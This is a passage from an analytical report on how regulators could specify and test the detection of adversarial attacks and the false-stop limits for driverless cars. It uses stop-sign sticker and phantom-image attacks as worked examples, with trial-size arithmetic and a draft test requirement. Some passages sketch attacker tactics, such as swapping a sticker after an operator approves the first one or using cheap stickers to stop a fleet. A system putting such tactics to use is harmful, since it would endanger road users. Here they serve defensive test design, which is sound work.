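Fleet-level reporting limits how many cars one object can stop. In the junction example, if the fleet shares an operator's reading of the sign after the first stop, the sticker causes one stop instead of 450. That is about 44 stops per million hours, well below the limit of 466.

The fleet should share the message "there is a stop sign here" rather than "ignore alarms at this junction". If cars are told to ignore alarms, an attacker can put up a harmless sticker, wait for an operator to approve it, and replace it with one that hides the sign. Every car in the fleet would then miss the second attack. If cars are told that there is a stop sign, they stop at the line whatever the second sticker does. The shared answer should also lapse when the sign's appearance changes, so that a new sticker leads to a new check. For a phantom obstacle, the equivalent message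 would be "nothing is there", which operators should not share because it becomes dangerous as soon as a real pedestrian stands in the same place.

Reports can also spread the disruption. Shuvo and Hossain simulated cars that warn one another by radio, and found that false emergency messages from deceived cars congested the network and lengthened the longest gaps between safety updates by 68–89%. Similarly, if a fleet reroutes around every suspect place, a few stickers could keep all its cars out of a neighbourhood. A company can reduce this risk by having a person check a report before other cars change their routes. *Phantom of the ADAS* concludes that communication between vehicles might leave attackers fewer opportunities but would not eliminate the attacks.

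### Legal deterrence

Deliberately obstructing traffic is already illegal in many places, and prosecution is the only countermeasure here that cannot suppress a warranted stop, because it does not change the car. In January 2020, Nassi and colleagues wrote that attacks of this kind had not yet occurred outside research, partly because attackers risked exposing their identity. Remote phantoms weaken that deterrent because an image shown on a screen for a fraction of a second leaves no evidence at the scene, unlike a sticker on a sign.

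Vehicle records could restore some of the attacker's risk of being caught. If a car keeps the video and lidar data from just before each alarm, investigators may be able to show that someone manipulated the scene and find other scenes that match. The manoeuvre records that the EU requires may not be enough, because a time, a position and a reason would not identify a culprit. Deterrence also works poorly on protesters who want to be seen and on attackers who hack a billboard from another country.

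### What the requirement would have to add

The requirement needs a separate limit on stops triggered by attackers, because these are neither silent failures nor false stops. The limit should take the form Lorenz and colleagues suggest, a worst-case guarantee on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain. An average over ordinary driving would be inadequate because the attacker chooses when and where the alarms happen.

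A vehicle requirement could do this by defining a smaller class of attacks, *B*, within the class *A* that the vehicle must detect. *B* would contain the cheap attacks that one person could easily repeat, such as a single small sticker. Under any attack in *B*, the vehicle would have to keep driving correctly, or resume doing so within a stated time after a brief slowdown. Under the remaining attacks in *A*, it could raise an alarm and stop.

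For the smaller class only, this brings back the demand for correct perception that the correct-or-alarm requirement was meant to avoid. It also needs more redundancy. With three independent readings of the same fact, a car can either outvote one false reading and drive on, or treat any disagreement as an alarm and so detect two false readings. It cannot do both, because a two-to-one split looks the same whether one reading is false or two are. With four readings, the car can continue on a three-to-one split and raise an alarm on a two-to-two split. A permanent stop sign might have four sources: the camera's reading, the sign's shape, a map and the fleet's earlier observations, although a single sticker could affect the first two together. A temporary sign put up that morning may have only the first two.

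For attacks outside *B*, the requirement could limit the consequences instead:

- how many stops a single manipulated object may cause across a fleet
- how many cars may be stationary at once because of alarms
- how long each may block a live lane before someone moves it

The fallback would also need enough capacity to cope with an attack. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that it must be able to handle the system's full load, which for remote assistance would mean having enough staff to help every car at once. Few companies could afford that, so a more realistic rule might require companies to move cars to safe places before requests outnumber the operators.

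Countermeasures that a manufacturer adds to meet these limits must not create new silent failures. The vehicle should therefore have to meet the original correct-or-alarm requirement with all its countermeasures running, including after a series of decoy alarms and after an operator has approved a sign that an attacker then alters.

Even then, the limits would not cap the total harm. If each new sticker stops only one car before the fleet learns about it, someone who puts up four a day still pushes the hypothetical fleet past its break-even limit. The vehicle's design can make each sticker nearly worthless to the attacker, but the number of stickers depends on policing and on how many people want to stop the cars.

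## How could detection and false-stop rates be specified and tested?

A regulator could test most of a correct-or-alarm requirement with a few hundred staged encounters and a few hundred thousand kilometres of ordinary driving. The result would depend heavily on what the tester counts and would hold only for attacks like the ones the tester tried.

### Encounters and hours instead of frames

Researchers often report false alarms per frame, but passengers and other drivers experience them per hour or per kilometre. If a camera takes *r* frames a second and the detector wrongly flags a share *p* of clean frames, the number of false flags per hour is

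*3,600·r·p*

An attack detector that checks 10 frames a second with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame produces 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 1.4 km at 50 km/h.

At an average of 30 km/h, a limit of one false stop per 100,000 km allows only one in about 3,300 hours of driving, or one in 120 million frames.

A limit per kilometre also allows more false stops per hour on faster roads. One false stop per 100,000 km is 300 per million hours at 30 km/h, which is below the break-even limit of 466 in the earlier invented example. At 100 km/h it is 1,000 per million hours, more than twice that limit. A regulator could set one limit per kilometre and another per hour, and require the vehicle to meet both.

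Testers should score detection per attack encounter and count only failures that raise no alarm as misses. However, this rule credits the detector even when an attack is too weak to work. When Wang and colleagues tried published attacks on commercial cars, 28 of 30 combinations had no effect, so a car with no detector would have scored 93%. Testers should therefore run each attack with the detector off first, and score the detector only on attacks that work.

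*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes two kinds of monitor for software that finds runways in camera images. One flags unusual inputs, and the other flags inputs on which the model will fail. These differ because a model can handle some unusual images and fail on some ordinary ones.

### Waiting for several alarms in a row

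Waiting for several flags in a row before raising the alarm would work extremely well if false flags were independent. The table compares independent and clustered flags for the detector with 36 false flags an hour. In the clustered case, each false flag has a 90% chance of being followed by another, as might happen while a shadow stays in view, so the 36 flags come in 3.6 bursts an hour of about ten frames each.

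| Flags in a row needed | False alarms if flags are independent | False alarms if flags cluster | Minimum added delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 an hour | 3.6 an hour | None | None |
| 2 | One in 28 hours | 3.2 an hour | 0.1 seconds | 1.4 m |
| 3 | One in 28,000 hours | 2.9 an hour | 0.2 seconds | 2.8 m |
| 10 | Practically none | 1.4 an hour | 0.9 seconds | 12.5 m |
| 91 | Practically none | One in 3,600 hours | 9 seconds | 125 m |

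If flags are independent, a detector that waits for three in a row easily meets a limit of one false stop per 100,000 km, and the car travels less than three metres during the wait. If flags cluster, as they probably do in practice and did in the tests by Kaur and colleagues, the detector needs 91 in a row to meet the same limit, and by then the car is far past the junction.

The wait is also longer if the detector is weak. If it flags each attacked frame independently with 90% probability, it takes 3.7 frames on average to flag three in a row. At 40%, it takes about 24 frames, or 2.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 34 metres.

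A requirement should therefore set its limits for the final alarm, after any voting, and the tester should measure that alarm's rates directly. Calculating them by multiplying per-frame rates can be wrong by a factor of tens of thousands.

### Measure what the vehicle does

The tester also has to choose at which stage of the vehicle's system to measure errors. Measuring how often the neural network misclassifies a stop sign is cheapest, but that rate is a poor predictor of whether the car will run the sign.

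In their stop-sign study, Wang and colleagues improved one attack by concentrating on the sizes at which an approaching camera most often sees the sign. Its overall success rate against the object detector rose only from 71.2% to 74.2%, but in simulation a car at 25 mph ran the sign in 90% of runs, up from zero. The improvement came mostly at the distances that decide whether the car can stop, where success rose from 33.1% to 54.7%. Another improved attack, on a newer object detector, had an overall success rate of 62.3%. It made the car run the sign every time at 35 mph, in 80% of runs at 30 mph and never at 25 mph.

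Whether an attack succeeds depends on the car's braking and tracking software as well as the network. At 35 mph, one of the original attacks never succeeded when the car could brake at 6 m/s². At 3.4 m/s², which is closer to the EU's target for a minimal-risk manoeuvre, it succeeded in 20% of runs. With tracking software that dropped a sign after five missed frames instead of six, it succeeded in 50%. A test that allows emergency braking could therefore pass a car that would fail with gentler braking.

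Nobody has a reliable formula for converting between attack results for a model and those for the whole vehicle. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found a lack of research on why some attacks on a model do not make the vehicle fail. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites this gap as a reason for closed-loop tests on real hardware, in which the car's reactions change what its camera captures next.

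Wang and colleagues' simulator treated frames as independent, dropping detections at random at the rates they had measured on printed signs. If the software discards a sign only after six misses in a row, and each frame has a 10% chance of a miss, independent misses will almost never cause it to discard the sign. In real driving, a single patch of glare could easily cause six misses in a row, so the simulation may understate the danger.

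A sensible procedure would screen thousands of candidate attacks by testing the network on a computer, then drive a real car towards the worst ones. A detection would count only if the car stopped before the line.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, offer a way to report the benefits and costs of a detector together. They give each test case a safety score, which falls if the vehicle causes harm, and a mission score, which falls if it stops making progress. They then compare the vehicle with and without its monitor, and with a hypothetical vehicle that perceives perfectly. Averaged over all cases,

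*safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it*

*residual hazard = safety with perfect perception − safety with the monitor*

*availability cost = mission score without the monitor − mission score with it*

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard that existed before anyone installed the monitor.

In an invented example, a car approaches 100 stop signs, 20 of them altered. Without a detector, it runs 10 of the altered signs. With one, it stops in time at 8 of those 10 and runs the other 2, but it also makes false stops at 5 clean signs. If running a sign scores 0 for safety and anything else scores 1, the average score rises from 0.90 to 0.98, so the safety gain is 0.08 and the residual hazard is 0.02. The availability cost is 0.05 if only the false stops count as lost progress, or 0.13 if the 8 correct stops count too, so the tester has to specify which stops are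 counted.

The averages also depend on the mix of cases. Guerin and colleagues assume that the test cases represent the vehicle's operating conditions. In this test, a fifth of the approaches are to signs with adversarial stickers, which is not the share on real roads, and nobody knows the true share. It is safer to report the two groups separately, as 2 silent failures in 20 altered approaches and 5 false stops in 80 clean ones. If a regulator did know the share, and the safety score included the harm done by stops, a positive safety gain would be the same as meeting the break-even condition.

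An experiment by Guerin and colleagues shows how much the verdict on a monitor can depend on the choice of scores. In the CARLA driving simulator, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in front of a car with an emergency braking system. The monitor stopped the car if it detected low contrast or bounding boxes that appeared suddenly. The team ran the scene 53 times with rain, smoke, glare and other disturbances to the image.

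| What the score counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and time spent moving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Measured frame by frame, the monitor seemed to remove three-quarters of the hazard with little downside. When scored by what happened to the car, it prevented half the accidents but cut availability by 80%, mainly because a single alarm ended the drive. The simulated car never moved off again, so the 80% overstates the loss for a car that can clear an alarm in seconds. The safety result is also weak evidence, because it rests on preventing about four accidents out of eight.

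The same paper includes a case in which false alarms reduced safety. A drone had to choose an emergency landing zone, and a monitor rejected zones that looked unsafe. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when scored on individual zones but only 0.108 when scored on where the drone finally landed, partly because rejecting a good zone sometimes left no safe alternative. A car has the same problem if it wrongly rejects its view of a clear shoulder and stops in a fast lane instead.

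*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses these metrics to compare perception monitors for road vehicles. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes simulations that run the same scenarios with and without the monitor. Comparing the two runs shows which accidents the monitor prevented and which of its interventions were unnecessary.

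### How many trials?

The number of trials follows from a short calculation. If a detector's true detection rate is *d*, the chance that it catches *n* independent attacks in a row is *dⁿ*. To support a claim that the rate is at least *d* with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough successes that a worse detector would have had less than a 5% chance of achieving them:

*n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(d)*

Supporting a claimed detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence takes 59 trials without a miss, and a claim of at least 99% takes 299. Supporting a false-stop limit at the same confidence takes about three times the claimed distance without a false stop, so a limit of one per 100,000 km needs about 300,000 km of driving.

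| Claim, at 95% confidence | No failures allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate of at least 95% | 59 trials | 93 | 124 |
| Detection rate of at least 99% | 299 trials | 473 | 628 |
| Detection rate of at least 99.9% | 2,995 trials | About 4,740 | About 6,300 |
| At most one false stop per 100,000 km | 300,000 km | 474,000 km | 630,000 km |

The tester must choose a column before starting. Otherwise, a manufacturer whose car fails on trial 40 can ask to continue testing until the results look better.

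A good product can easily fail the shortest tests. A detector that catches 99% of attacks has a 45% chance of missing at least one in 59 trials, and so failing a test of the 95% claim. If the test instead uses 93 trials and allows one miss, the chance of failing falls to 24%. A car would need a true false-stop rate of about one in 2.8 million km to have a 90% chance of completing 300,000 km without a false stop.

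Small samples support much weaker claims than they seem to. In the main test by Wang and colleagues, the original attacks caused no violations in ten simulated runs at each speed. With no violations in ten runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

One test car averaging 30 km/h would need 10,000 hours to cover 300,000 km, or nearly 14 months of continuous driving. The hypothetical fleet of 500 cars would cover it in a day and a third. A manufacturer could run the detector in such a fleet without connecting it to the brakes and record each time it would have stopped the car. People would then have to review the recordings to check that nobody had staged an attack. A day and a third in one city would be a poor sample, because the cars would pass the same junctions in the same weather. The test should therefore spread the distance over different seasons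 and the whole operational design domain.

### Why 59 successes do not cover the next attack

These calculations assume that the tester draws trials at random from the population that the claim describes. Fifty-nine drives past one sticker on one sunny afternoon give strong evidence about that sticker in that light, but little about other stickers or other light. Results may not transfer between signs even for the same car. In the commercial-car tests, the attack that reliably defeated one model's stop-sign function did not work on the same car's speed-limit function.

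Random sampling from a class of attacks would not solve the problem, because attackers do not choose at random. Suppose a detector always misses 1% of the sticker designs in a class and always catches the rest. It has a 55% chance of catching all 59 designs in a random test, but an attacker who finds one of the exceptions can succeed every time. PercepGuard's poor result against *FlyTrap* shows that this worry is realistic.

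A tester therefore has to search for the exceptions and state the limits of that search. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues audit a traffic-sign recogniser in three steps: the auditor chooses and justifies the parameters, describes the procedure, and gives a verdict of pass or fail. They required more than 90% accuracy in the worst case, a threshold they chose only as an example. The recogniser failed both tests, with 79% accuracy in simulated heavy rain and 21% under an attack that searched for the most harmful pixel changes within a fixed size limit. They note that physical attacks are a larger threat than digital ones and more important to test.

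Their limit was on the size of the change to the image. A test of a detector also needs a limit on effort, which would cover

- what the attack team knows, such as the full software including the detector
- how many days the team works
- how much computing time it gets
- how many signs it can print and try on the car

The team should then hand over its best designs, and the assessor should score them in fresh runs. If the team tries 200 stickers a few times each and picks the most successful one, its success may just have been luck, so the assessor cannot reuse those runs to measure how well it works. The assessor should also require the car to pass against each design separately, because averaging would let success against four easy stickers hide failure against a fifth.

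The resulting claim would be that a team with full access, a stated number of days and a stated amount of computing found no sticker in the class that caused silent failures in more than 5% of encounters. This is narrower than a detection rate alone, but more useful. A better-funded team or a student with a new method might still find such a sticker, which is a reason for the approval to expire after a fixed period.

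Part of this work can be automated. *A Benchmark for Security Evaluation of Adversarial Manoeuvre Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Emamy, Maugeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which software learns by trial and error to make another car fail. In preliminary results on a simulated highway, a trained attacker raised the failure rate by 10 percentage points. The attackers use only hostile driving, not false sensor signals, so the benchmark does not test perception attacks, but its method could serve as a model for doing so.

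Software updates weaken the evidence from earlier tests. Guerin and colleagues stress that their metrics describe a monitor only in combination with a particular perception model and set of conditions. If a manufacturer retrains the network, the stickers used in earlier attack tests may fail only because their designers tuned them to the old version. Rerunning those tests shows whether an old flaw has returned, but the attack team needs additional time to look for new flaws. For small updates, the assessor could reasonably start with a short automated search and repeat the full test only if that search finds something.

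### What emergency braking rules test

Automatic emergency braking is a useful precedent because it also has to stop the car when necessary but not otherwise. UN Regulation 152, the international rule for these systems in cars and vans, has been in force since 2020. It requires manufacturers to design them to avoid braking when no collision is imminent.

In the false-activation tests of the US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, the system must not add 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 m/s²) to the driver's own braking (eCFR, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*). A brief slowdown at 2 m/s² would therefore pass, but a minimal-risk manoeuvre at 4 m/s² would fail.

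4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* lists two false-activation scenarios, in which the car either drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks or passes between two vehicles outside its path. *Test Track Procedures for Heavy-Vehicle Forward Collision Warning and Automatic Emergency Braking* uses similar scenarios for trucks, with the vehicles parked in the lanes on either side, and counts even a warning as a false positive.

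Scenarios like these can show that a system does not have a particular known fault, such as braking for flat metal, but they cannot establish a rate. According to AB Dynamics, which sells test equipment, the US rule requires a 100% pass rate, but ten clean passes over a steel plate would still be compatible with false braking at one plate in four.

The test conditions also leave out many likely causes of false braking. The US standard excludes tests in rain or fog, towards a low sun, or under bridges and overhead signs. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that truckers have blamed false activations on the shadows of overpasses and on guardrails in bends. Tesla drivers have also described problems with shadows. A car could therefore pass both US scenarios and still brake for the shadows of overpasses.

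NHTSA discussed alternatives before it settled on these tests. The May 2024 rule, published on govinfo, has sections on documenting the manufacturer's process and on storing vehicle data. Stored data would be more useful than two track scenarios for a limit on false stops per kilometre, because it could cover the roads where the cars drive.

The rule also includes something like a correct-or-alarm requirement. The system must continuously detect its own malfunctions, including a loss of performance caused only by a blocked sensor, and notify the driver. This requirement is hard to enforce until testers know how to trigger such malfunctions. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed adding procedures to verify compliance, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*.

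None of this binds manufacturers yet. The standard applies to most vehicles made from 1 September 2029, and the November proposal would move that date to 1 September 2031, as CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reported. In its notice, quoted by Land Line, NHTSA expresses "uncertainty in whether the fleet can comply" in time. An industry group has also challenged the rule in court, but the case has been on hold since February 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

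### Sample sizes in the UN guidance

In April 2026 the European Commission proposed new guidance on paragraph 7.3.2.14 of the UN regulation on automated driving (document ADS-20-54). As GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, the text removes references to "user numbers" and to statistical methods for assessing sample size, and explains that "sufficient" refers to the scope of tests on the "fall-back response". The removals might make the UN rules seem to be moving away from statistical evidence.

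The summary does not specify whether that phrase means the system's own fallback, such as a stop, or the response of the fallback user, the person who takes over when the system asks. But a reference to user numbers makes most sense for tests with human participants, so the deletion probably concerns how many people a manufacturer must recruit. It is not evidence of a decision against sample sizes for detection rates.

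A companion proposal with the same date supports this reading by encouraging manufacturers to justify their number of participants with calculations of statistical significance. Another proposal, on judging whether tests cover enough situations, lists the operating environment, the vehicle's abilities, the types of scenario and the rules of the road, and notes that no single item is enough. An assessor could use the same list to decide where and when to stage attack encounters.

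### A draft requirement

The draft below is an illustration that no authority has proposed. Some of its numbers come from the calculations above, and the rest are invented. It covers one kind of attack, stickers on stop signs, for a driverless car that travels at up to 50 km/h.

| Item | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Attack class | Up to two printed stickers that together cover at most 10% of the sign, by day or under street lights | A team with full access to the software gets 30 working days, 2,000 hours on a graphics processor and 50 printed signs. It submits its five best designs that make the car run the sign with the detector off |
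| Detection rate | For each design, no silent failure in at least 95% of encounters | 59 fresh encounters per design, at varied speeds and in varied light, without a silent failure |
| Latency | The alarm leaves room to stop at the line at no more than 4 metres per second squared, with 0.3 seconds for the brakes to respond | In the same encounters, the assessor records where the alarm comes. At 50 km/h it must be at least 29 metres before the line |
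| Safe end state | The car stops before the line, in its lane and without contact, and waits until it or an operator has confirmed the sign | In the same encounters, with the stickers still in place and, in some, a car behind or a pedestrian crossing |
| False stops | At most one per 100,000 km and one per 2,000 hours | 300,000 km and 6,000 hours of ordinary driving across the operational design domain, without a false stop |
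| Induced stops | With one sticker covering at most 2% of the sign, the car obeys the sign and drives on within 30 seconds in at least 95% of encounters. One altered sign may leave at most two cars in a fleet waiting for help | The team gets the same budget again, this time to cause stops. Its five best designs face 59 encounters each, and a simulated fleet then drives past each one |

If the team finds no attack design that works with the detector off, the car has met the stricter demand for correct perception within that budget, and the assessor can skip to the last two rows.

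An encounter should count as a success only if the car reads the sign correctly, or if the alarm, its timing and the stop all work. If the requirement instead set a separate 95% success rate for each of those three steps, all three might work together only 86% of the time.

The staged runs would be a small part of the cost. Two sets of five attack designs, with 59 encounters per design, make 590 runs, or about 100 hours on a track at ten minutes per run. Most of the effort would go into designing the attacks and reviewing the recordings from ordinary driving. A 99% requirement would need 2,990 runs and about 500 hours, which a large manufacturer could also afford.

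A 95% detection rate looks low for a sign that many cars pass. At the hypothetical junction with 150 passes a day, it would allow seven or eight silent failures a day from one sticker. The limit on induced stops helps here, because a company could hardly meet it without sharing a confirmed sign with its whole fleet. If encounters are independent and the first alarm leads to a prompt warning, the expected number of silent failures before that alarm is

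*(1 − d)/d*

or about 0.05 at a 95% detection rate. The assumption of independence can fail here too. A sticker that deceives the car only in low evening sun could get past every car for half an hour, so the assessor should stage some of the 59 encounters in whatever conditions the attack team considers worst.
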